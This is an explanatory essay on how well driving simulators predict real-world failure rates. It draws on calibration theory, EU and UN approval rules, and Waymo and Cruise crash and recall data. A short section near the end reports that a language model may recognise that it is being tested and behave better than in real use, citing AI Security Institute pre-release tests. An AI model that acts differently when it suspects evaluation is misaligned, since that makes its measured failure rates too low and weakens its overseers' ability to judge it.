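A difference of 5 metres matters little when testing whether the car stays in its lane, but it determines whether the car hits a pedestrian 28 metres ahead. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, therefore ties validation to purpose, requiring a simulation model to be "an accurate representation of the real world from the perspective of the intended uses".

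The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows the danger of using a simulator outside the conditions it was calibrated for. A piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. They had calibrated it on pieces of up to about 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted that the foam could have cut right through the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted the prediction, partly because the program had overestimated damage in earlier tests. The foam had struck the panels on the wing's leading edge, which are made of a different material, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry.

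### Learning the simulator's error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, treat the simulator's error as something to estimate from data. They write each real measurement $z_i$, taken in situation $x_i$, as

$$z_i=\rho\,\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+e_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the simulator's output and $\theta$ is its unknown parameters, such as the strength of the brakes. The scaling factor $\rho$ is 1 in the examples below. The discrepancy function $\delta$ is the simulator's remaining error in each situation, and $e_i$ is measurement noise. Unlike the discrepancy term in the earlier bounds, which is a single number added to a failure rate, $\delta$ varies with the situation and has the units of the output, such as metres for a stopping distance.

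Nobody knows the shape of $\delta$ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions in which nearby situations have similar errors. Suppose engineers fix the braking at 8 m/s² and expect errors of around 5 metres that change noticeably over 5 m/s of speed. One test at 20 m/s shows an error of 5 metres. A common choice of Gaussian process then predicts an error of 3.0 metres at 15 m/s, with a standard deviation of 4.0 metres, and an error of 0.7 metres at 10 m/s, with a standard deviation of 5.0 metres.

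The estimate at 10 m/s is appropriately uncertain, because the method has no data there. It predicts a stopping distance of about 6.9 metres, with a 40% chance of more than 8. An engineer who needs to know whether the car would hit a pedestrian 8 metres ahead has to run a test at 10 m/s. The correction is informative mainly near real measurements, so it helps little in rare situations that nobody has measured.

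With this equation, engineers can also explain the 5 metres in two ways. They can change the parameter, assuming that the brakes are weaker than they thought, or keep it and attribute the error to something the simulator leaves out, such as a delay before the brakes act.

| Speed | Simulator as built | Weaker brakes (6.67 m/s²) | Brakes that act after 0.25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 7.5 m | 8.75 m |
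| 20 m/s | 25 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 67.5 m | 63.75 m |

Tests at 20 m/s would fit both explanations equally well, no matter how many were run. At 10 m/s, the car with weaker brakes stops before reaching a pedestrian 8 metres ahead, but the car with delayed brakes does not.

*Learning About Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) illustrates this problem with a simple machine. An effort $x$ produces work equal to $0.65x/(1+x/20)$, but the simulator calculates the work as $\theta x$. With efforts between 0.2 and 4, the best fit for $\theta$ is about 0.57 instead of 0.65, and more data only make the wrong value look more certain. At an effort of 6, outside the data, the fitted simulator predicts 3.4 when the true value is 3.0.

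Adding a discrepancy function made the predictions correct within the range of the data. But Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true $\theta$ only when they also built in realistic knowledge about the discrepancy, for instance that it shrinks to zero as the effort does. They argue that this is typical, because the data alone cannot separate a wrong parameter from physics missing from the simulator.

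Developers who fit a simulator's settings to recordings of ordinary driving face the same risk, because the fitted friction or motor strength can compensate for something missing from the simulator.

### Whether a model of an open system can be verified

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made a more general objection in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They were concerned with models such as those that predict whether groundwater will carry waste out of an underground repository. They use "verified" to mean shown to be true, which is a stronger claim than the engineers' claim about solving equations. They accept that a program's answer can be checked against an exact mathematical solution, but point out that agreement between the two is no evidence that either matches nature.

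They argue that we can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where we know everything that affects the result. Natural systems are open, since some of the inputs are always unknown or only estimated. When a model's prediction comes true, the model may be right, but a different model could have made the same prediction, or two errors could have cancelled out. In the braking table, for example, two incompatible models both give 30 metres at 20 m/s. Successful predictions can therefore support a model to some degree but never verify it.

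A public road is an open system too, because no simulator includes everything that can affect a drive there.

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, argues in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not whether it is true. The weaker-brakes model is false if the real problem is a delay, but it is still adequate for predicting stops from 20 m/s on the same road.

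Parker's account answers Oreskes and colleagues where tests can check that a simulator is adequate for its purpose. A few hundred paired runs can show that a simulator is adequate for finding failures worth investigating, or for telling a good policy from a bad one. But to claim that a simulator is adequate for showing that a car fails less than once in a million runs is to make a claim about rare events. A developer who has no real data on those events has to assume that the simulator is adequate, and Parker's account does not supply the missing evidence. Oreskes and colleagues would probably accept the more modest uses, since they see models mainly as guides to further study, including which data to collect.

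### What regulators ask for

The EU regulation has the most detailed public rules on when virtual tests count towards approval. Part 4 of its third annex requires the manufacturer to produce a "simulation handbook" that covers the following matters:

- **Management.** The manufacturer stores every simulator version that produced data for certification and can trace each result back to its version.
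- **People and data.** The manufacturer documents the training of the teams involved and the quality of the data used to fit and validate the models.
- **Verification.** This includes checks for flaws in the code, estimates of numerical error such as the one-metre error above, and an analysis of which parameters affect the results most.
- **Validation.** The manufacturer chooses measures such as detection rate, speed or time to collision, and compares simulated with real values. It can do this for single components or for the whole system, as Fremont and colleagues did with their car and pedestrian dummy.
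- **Uncertainty.** The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, works out its effect on the results and adds safety margins accordingly.

Part 4 tests the sim-to-real gap in a single clause, which requires the manufacturer to justify that "the tolerance for sim-real correlation is acceptable for the test objective". Under a later clause, the threshold is "defined during the M&S analysis", where M&S means modelling and simulation. The manufacturer supplies that analysis, and the approval authority assesses it and may run its own physical tests. Part 4 sets no numerical limit on the gap.

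There is a good reason not to set one tolerance for every simulator, since half a metre could be generous for a motorway and far too loose for a car park. But the manufacturer then proposes the standard its own simulator has to meet, and the outcome depends on how hard the authority questions it. Another clause is very demanding if read literally, because it requires enough validation scenarios for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No set of tests can guarantee that for an open system, so in practice the manufacturer has to argue for it.

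The regulation's annex on performance does give an indicative real-world rate of one fatality per ten million hours of operation. If a discrepancy term allowed one extra fatal failure in a million 30-second runs, that would add 1.2 such failures per 10,000 hours, or 1,200 times the indicative rate. None of the validation measures listed in Part 4 comes close to detecting a difference that small.

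The regulation also requires manufacturers to report every year after approval on how their vehicles perform, and to show that the results are consistent with the safety performance assessed before the vehicles went on sale. These reports could reveal that a simulator was too lenient, at least for events common enough to occur in a fleet.

That fleet used to be small, because the EU limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for the valet-parking tests. The amendment does not change the rules on simulator credibility.

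### The UN rules of 2026

The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries with other systems. The American regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation to help form the US government's position.

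The UN Regulation, which will be No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (UN, 2026), the countries in the agreement have six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object.

Like the EU, the UN relies on the manufacturer's argument. Session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describe the UN drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A June 2026 proposal listed on the same page would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and identify its limitations.

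UN experts are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. A workshop considered a British and European proposal based on Regulation No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs reports that its unresolved questions include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, where any numerical limit on the gap between virtual and physical results would have to be set. A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems already has an annex on simulator credibility, with nearly the same title as the EU's.

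Standards from outside the car industry follow the same pattern. NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the Columbia accident. It grades a simulation from 0 to 4 on factors including verification, validation, the quality of its input data and its users' qualifications. For validation, the top grades require agreement with experiments on the problem of interest or with data from the real system. Each project decides how close the agreement has to be and which grade is good enough. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for performance on the road.

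A developer can therefore comply with any of these documents and still have no bound on how far the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one. Compliance does produce a written record of the simulator's limits, which an assessor can challenge.

### What researchers actually compare

If the acceptable gap depends on the use, someone has to work out how a simulator's errors affect test results. Lambertenghi and colleagues looked for evidence of this effect in their October 2026 mapping of research on the gap in driving tests. They searched 4,195 publications, selected 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it, and grouped what the studies compared into four families.

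| What the study compared | Number of studies | Most common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 | How often the system detects objects |
| The driving system's behaviour or path | 96 | Speed |
| The motion of the vehicle | 37 | Acceleration |
| Safety outcomes | 34 | Collision rate |

Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one family, nine used at least three, and three used all four. About one study in seven compared safety outcomes, even though a failure rate measures those outcomes.

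Using one family can be enough. A team that builds a better lidar model, for example, may only need to compare lidar data. But a claim about failures involves a chain of effects, in which a simulator error changes how the car behaves and that change turns a pass into a fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that better images can leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict when the car is close to its braking limit. They could not determine how many of the studies trace the whole chain. Even a study that uses all four families may report them without showing how one affects another.

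The real data used for comparison were often limited too. In 55 studies, the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle were all real, and 50 of these studies used a physical vehicle or other hardware in experiments. Another 40 studies had no reference for any of the three. Four out of five studies released no code or data, so other teams cannot easily repeat the comparison. The search covered only peer-reviewed work since 2018, and companies may have better unpublished evidence.

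Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers run the same tests in simulation and reality and report all four combinations of pass and fail, with separate figures for routine cases and those near the limit. They also point out that updating the simulator or retraining the driving system can make some old comparisons out of date.

### Fitting a simulator to crash records

One way to connect a simulator to safety outcomes is to make its crash rate match the real one. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) did this for simulated traffic in *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, using NeuralNDE, a simulator from the group that later built TeraSim. According to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the method requires simulated traffic to match real traffic in the rate, type and severity of crashes, and in near misses,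 speeds, following distances and yielding.

NeuralNDE first learns from recordings how vehicles move around each other. Such a model makes small mistakes, and because real crashes are rare, even a few mistakes produce far too many crashes. A second component therefore detects movements that are about to cause a collision. It lets each one happen with a set probability, and a third component changes the rest into safe movements. If the uncorrected traffic would crash 100 times in a given distance and police records imply one crash, the team can set that probability to about 1%.

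The simulated crash rate is realistic because the team chose the probability that produces it, so the match is not an independent test of the simulator. A real test would be to fit the simulator at one roundabout and check whether it correctly predicts the crash rate at another with different traffic, without further adjustment. The probability can also compensate for other errors, like the parameter in Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's machine. If the learned drivers brake too late, for example, a lower probability can restore the right number of crashes while leaving the late braking in every near miss.

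Police records are also an imperfect target, because they leave out minor collisions that nobody reports. The calibrated rate describes crashes between human drivers. A self-driving car that waits longer at a roundabout than people do will put the simulated drivers in situations that are rare in the recordings, and its own crash rate there remains a prediction. NeuralNDE is still a better starting point than traffic with an arbitrary crash rate, because estimating a self-driving car's failure rate requires other drivers who make mistakes about as often as real ones.

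### When the real test is also a simulation

Validation often compares a simulator with a test track rather than with real driving conditions. Xia and colleagues studied this problem for rain. Test centres spray water from overhead nozzles to check how well a car's sensors work in rain, and usually describe the spray by its nominal intensity in millimetres per hour.

The team measured the size and speed of the drops at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, using the facility's "drizzle" setting. Average intensity ranged from 6.4 mm/h along one path to 15.8 mm/h along another. The spray also contained many more small, slow drops than real rain. Other facilities have similar problems. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at an outdoor rain field where a nominal intensity of 50 mm/h measured about 31 mm/h.

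They therefore rate each path that a sensor might take through the spray. At each point on the path, they compare the drops with the average for real rain of similar intensity, taken from more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China, and give the point a realism score, where 1 is a perfect match. They then average the intensity along the path, giving more weight to the more realistic points, and calculate the uncertainty of that average. The uncertainty is larger if the path has a low realism score, or if a lidar aimed at a dummy 20 metres away receives a different signal than it does in real rain.

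The two best paths had intensities of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h, and realism scores of 0.43 and 0.46. The narrow ranges describe how well the team knows the average intensity, not how realistic the drops were. Scores below 0.5 mean that even on these paths the drops differed considerably from real ones. The ranges may also be too narrow. Intensity along the first path varied by about 17% around its mean, so nine measurements would give a standard error of about 0.6 mm/h, twice the reported figure, though the weighting may explain part of the difference.

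Xia and colleagues use the scores to choose between paths and don't set a minimum score for a usable path. Their real-rain data also stop at 20 mm/h, so they cannot yet rate simulations of heavier rain. But the measurements show that developers who validate a computer model of rain against a spray facility may be copying the facility's errors, so a car that passes in both may still fail in real rain.

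### A company's realism score

Companies sometimes express their whole case for trusting a simulator as one number. Waabi's 99.7% realism score comes from paired trials, so it measures how closely a simulated drive resembles the real drive in the same situation. If the company collects the pairs consistently, the score is useful for tracking whether the simulator is improving.

A resemblance figure such as 99.7% cannot be converted into a failure rate, because the same percentage is compatible with very different gaps between simulation and reality. If 99.7% were the share of runs in which the two agree on pass or fail, the real failure rate could still exceed the simulated one by up to 3,000 per million. If it were an average similarity between paths, the remaining 0.3% could be a few centimetres in every run, which would hardly matter, or a complete mismatch in three runs out of 1,000,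 possibly the ones in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

Waabi's figure would be more informative for a safety claim if the company also reported separate scores for ordinary and dangerous situations, the number of pairs in each, and how many runs passed in simulation but failed in reality.

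## What deployed systems show about earlier predictions

Once a fleet has driven enough real miles, its operator can compare the failure rate it predicted with the one it observes. The comparison is fair only if both rates count the same kind of event, for the same software on the same roads. Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, have published enough data to attempt this comparison, but neither company's data meets all these conditions.

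### Collisions that safety drivers prevented

In 2019, nearly all of Waymo's driving around Phoenix took place with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Operators prevent some collisions, so the number that happen with an operator on board understates how often the cars would crash alone. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, estimated the missing collisions by simulating what would have happened if the operators had not taken over:

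1. They started a simulated car with the real car's position and speed at the takeover, gave it the recorded sensor data, and let the same version of the software drive on for a few seconds.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people brake and swerve, because a person might have reacted differently to the simulated car.
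4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the impact speed and angle.

This requires much less simulation than a fully synthetic drive, because everything before the takeover is real. But the result still depends on what the other person would have done. In one case, a car was driving towards the Waymo in the wrong lane at night. The simulated Waymo stopped, but the team assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, so the simulation ended in a 29 mph collision. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no collision. The models of human behavior give one fixed response to each situation, although Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that differences in human reaction time can decide whether a collision happens.

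The data cover 6.1 million miles driven with operators and 65,000 without. The cars made contact with something 20 times in reality, and 27 more contacts occurred in simulations of what would have happened had the operator not taken over. The paper counts two of the real contacts as simulated because the simulation showed a worse result without the operator. The published total is therefore 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, or 7.6 per million miles.

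That rate can't be compared with ordinary crash statistics because it includes events as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. A better comparison uses only the contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in any vehicle. There were eight, three actual and five simulated, or 1.3 per million miles. Waymo now publishes almost the same measure for its driverless cars. Through June 2026, the rate was 0.29 per million miles overall and 0.30 in Phoenix.

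The later Phoenix rate is less than a quarter of the earlier estimate. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, a difference this large would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Most of the difference is in certain types of crash.

| Crashes with an airbag deployment | Actual, 2019–20 | Simulated, 2019–20 | Per million miles, 2019–20 | Driverless crashes through June 2026 | Per million miles through June 2026 |
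|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections or with turning vehicles | 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 12 | 0.04 |
| Rear-end | 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 34 | 0.13 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0.09 |
| All | 3 | 5 | 1.3 | 79 | 0.29 |

The later figures cover five metropolitan areas, and the two sources may sort crashes into types slightly differently. The earlier estimated rate for intersection crashes is still about 18 times the later one, and four of the five crashes used to estimate it were simulated. The drop in the rate of rear-end crashes could easily be due to chance, since the earlier rate is based on only two events.

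One explanation is that the simulation overestimated crashes by including some that real drivers would have avoided. Another is that Waymo's software became much better at intersections, which the company was working on. The roads also differed, since the earlier cars drove only in one part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. The published data can't separate these explanations.

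Schwall and colleagues decided against simulating the 2019 takeovers with newer Waymo software because engineers had used those events to improve it. The result would have been too favourable, just as a policy's results are too favourable when it is tested in the simulator it was trained in.

The simulation could also have missed collisions. It produced 27 contacts and showed no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers, so there were at least 27,000 takeovers. If one in 1,000 of the apparently safe ones would have ended in contact, perhaps because the other driver was distracted at the critical moment, there would be another 27 contacts. Nobody can check this directly, because the operator took over in every case.

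The driverless miles in the same paper provide a small direct test. At the rates for cars with operators, including the simulated contacts, 65,000 miles should produce about 0.5 contacts. The driverless cars had one, when another car hit a Waymo from behind hard enough to set off the striking car's airbag. One event is compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 86 contacts per million miles. The test is also biased, because Schwall and colleagues extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include that collision, the only one until then.

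None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause severe injuries. If we treat the simulated outcomes as real, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5 such crashes per million miles. Waymo now reports 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, or about three crashes in 271.3 million miles. Its definition is not quite the same, but the bound appears to have held, since the reported rate is more than 40 times lower. Schwall and colleagues did not rely on this bound. They wrote that 6.1 million miles were too few for meaningful conclusions about severe crashes, and that Waymo used other methods to assess them.

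Waymo compares its current crash rates with those of human drivers on similar roads. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes and 1.61 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rates are 95% and 82% lower. Waymo calls this comparison "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to assess whether its cars are ready for the road. The comparison is good evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers on these roads, but it doesn't test how accurately Waymo predicted its own failure rate.

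### Cruise's estimate after a crash

Cruise published a rate for one kind of failure only after that failure had happened, on 2 October 2023. That day, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but still hit them. The Cruise car's software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged the person forward.

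According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company then spent about three weeks reviewing its past driving data and running "extensive simulation tests" of similar situations. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. The report does not explain the calculation, so we don't know how much of the estimate came from simulation or whether it allows for the simulator's errors.

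In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At the two ends of the range, a defect that causes one such crash every 100 million miles would add about 3% to that rate, and a defect that causes one every 10 million miles would add about 26%. These percentages are probably too high, because not every collision that risks a serious injury causes one.

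The crash is some evidence for the higher end of the range. A fleet that had driven 5 million miles would have a 39% chance of at least one such crash if the rate were one in 10 million miles, but only a 5% chance if it were one in 100 million. Cruise's report doesn't include the fleet's mileage or this kind of check.

Cruise could simulate the situation in October because it knew what to look for. To find the defect earlier, a tester would have had to include a pedestrian lying in front of the car in a test and check what the car did after the impact as well as before it. The report mentions no such tests before the crash.

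Nobody will ever compare the estimate with an observed rate, because Cruise paused its driverless fleet on the day it completed the estimate and then changed the software. According to the report, a car with the update would have stayed still in the October crash, but that claim covers only one situation. Showing that the new software drags a pedestrian less than once in 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without such an event.

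The estimate also covers only one way of injuring a pedestrian. NHTSA had been investigating Cruise over two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of its cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The estimate would not include those failures unless the defect in the October crash also caused them.

Earlier in 2023, Cruise had made a simpler prediction about a scenario in which its software could misjudge the movement of articulated vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* stated that the scenario "would not recur" after an update in March. This amounts to predicting a rate of zero, which a single recurrence would disprove.

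### Waymo's school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. In September 2025, a routine software update caused some of Waymo's cars to stop for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, which sometimes led it to classify the car as being in the school bus's way.

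Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not have revealed this fault, which first appeared in the release of 20 August.

The first known incident was on 22 September. After the first reports, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened already. Waymo later counted 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, the cars would have driven about 18 million miles from the wide release of the update in mid-September to the end of the repair on 17 November, which gives 0.7 citations per million miles. The true rate of violations was higher, since the first known incident led to no citation.

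Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, after "successful validation", according to the recall report. The report doesn't describe the validation, mention simulation or predict how often the cars would still pass a stopped bus. But Waymo believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

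Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five violations happened after Waymo's assurance of 5 November, but some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. Later incidents are clearer evidence that the violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that in December the district provided seven buses and a parking lot for tests with two Waymo cars. By late January the district had recorded 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026), and its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall.

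One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

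A simulation of the driving software alone would not produce this failure, however accurate its physics. The simulation would also need remote assistants who make mistakes as often as real ones do. The recall's fix addressed how the car judges whether it is blocking the bus, so a successful test of that judgement could reveal nothing about the assistants.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a software fix for school-bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public and that the query is not a finding against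 the company. It also reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

Without the total, we can't tell from "most" whether the fix worked. The fault was active for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. If NHTSA's incidents run until the query opened, they also cover about 35 school weeks after the repair. At a constant weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would then fall after the fix. If just over half did, the weekly rate fell by about three-quarters, and if 95% did, it rose to almost five times its earlier level. The number of miles driven each week probably changed too, so the rate per mile is even harder to calculate.

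The violations continued after the fix. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers could still be true. In the January incident, one Waymo car and five vehicles driven by people passed the stopped bus. To test the claim, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars meet a stopped school bus and how often they pass it illegally, along with the same figures for human drivers.

### Language models

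Developers of language models can make a similar prediction by replaying recorded conversations. They let a new model continue from some point in each conversation, measure how often it fails, and compare that rate with the rate after release. Like Waymo's simulated takeovers, each test uses real data until the new model takes over. After that, the developers must simulate the user's replies and the results of any tools the model uses.

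Developers have published few comparisons of predicted and observed failure rates, even though failures would accumulate quickly after release. In a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 100 times a day, although somebody would still have to detect it.

A language model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses weakening oversight. In the institute's tests of a model before release, the model often considered whether it was being evaluated. If such a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and more tests of the same kind will not correct it. Replaying real conversations may make a test harder to recognize, but simulated tools can still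 reveal it.

### Why the comparisons remain incomplete

Every comparison between a predicted failure rate and the rate in deployment reflects both errors in the prediction and changes made after it. These changes are often deliberate, because operators who discover a failure have good reason to fix it before it happens again.

Software changes most often, and Waymo's published rates combine many releases, so a bad release can be hard to see in the average. Suppose ten releases cover the same distance. Nine have 0.2 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, and the tenth has 1.1. The average is 0.29. If Waymo published results by version, the bad release would stand out, because over 10 million miles it would have about 11 of these crashes instead of two.

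We would learn little about serious injuries even from results for each software version. At two million miles a week, a release in service for eight weeks covers 16 million miles. At Waymo's overall rate, that distance would include about 0.18 serious-injury crashes. A release five times as dangerous would have about 0.9, and a 41% chance of having none before the next update replaced it.

Operators also change where and how fast their cars drive. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled 4,488 vehicles after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. The company had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix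 Isn't Ready Yet*).

While the cars stay off freeways, they can't enter a closed freeway lane, so the observed rate of that failure will be zero. Staying off freeways makes passengers safer, but the zero rate is not evidence that the software has improved or that any earlier prediction for freeways was right. To distinguish better software from less freeway driving, a developer would have to report failures per freeway mile. Similarly, school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to operate while pupils were travelling to and from school. If the company had agreed, the number of school bus violations would have fallen without any change to the software.

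Companies have some choice over what data they release, which can limit the failure rates others can calculate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that its researchers judged 22% of these serious enough for a police report, including 89 involving Waymo cars and 50 involving Cruise cars. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because mileage wasn't available for the other companies. Without mileage, the 50 Cruise crashes don't show whether Cruise's cars crashed often or rarely.

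Selective publication can make a whole industry look safer than it is. Companies with low crash rates have more reason to publish their mileage than companies with high ones, so the published rates would come mainly from the safer companies. Published evidence about simulators has the same problem, because a company has little reason to announce that its simulator's predictions were wrong.

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by publishing a prediction before release. The developer would specify the software version, the roads, the exact event to be counted, the expected rate, and the number of miles after which it will report the result. Suppose the prediction is 0.3 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, tested over 20 million miles. If the prediction is right, the fleet should have about six crashes, and the count will be between 2 and 11 about 96% of the time.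 If the real rate is three times the predicted one, the count will exceed 11 about 94% of the time. If the real rate is twice the predicted one, the count will be 11 or lower nearly half the time, and the error will go undetected.
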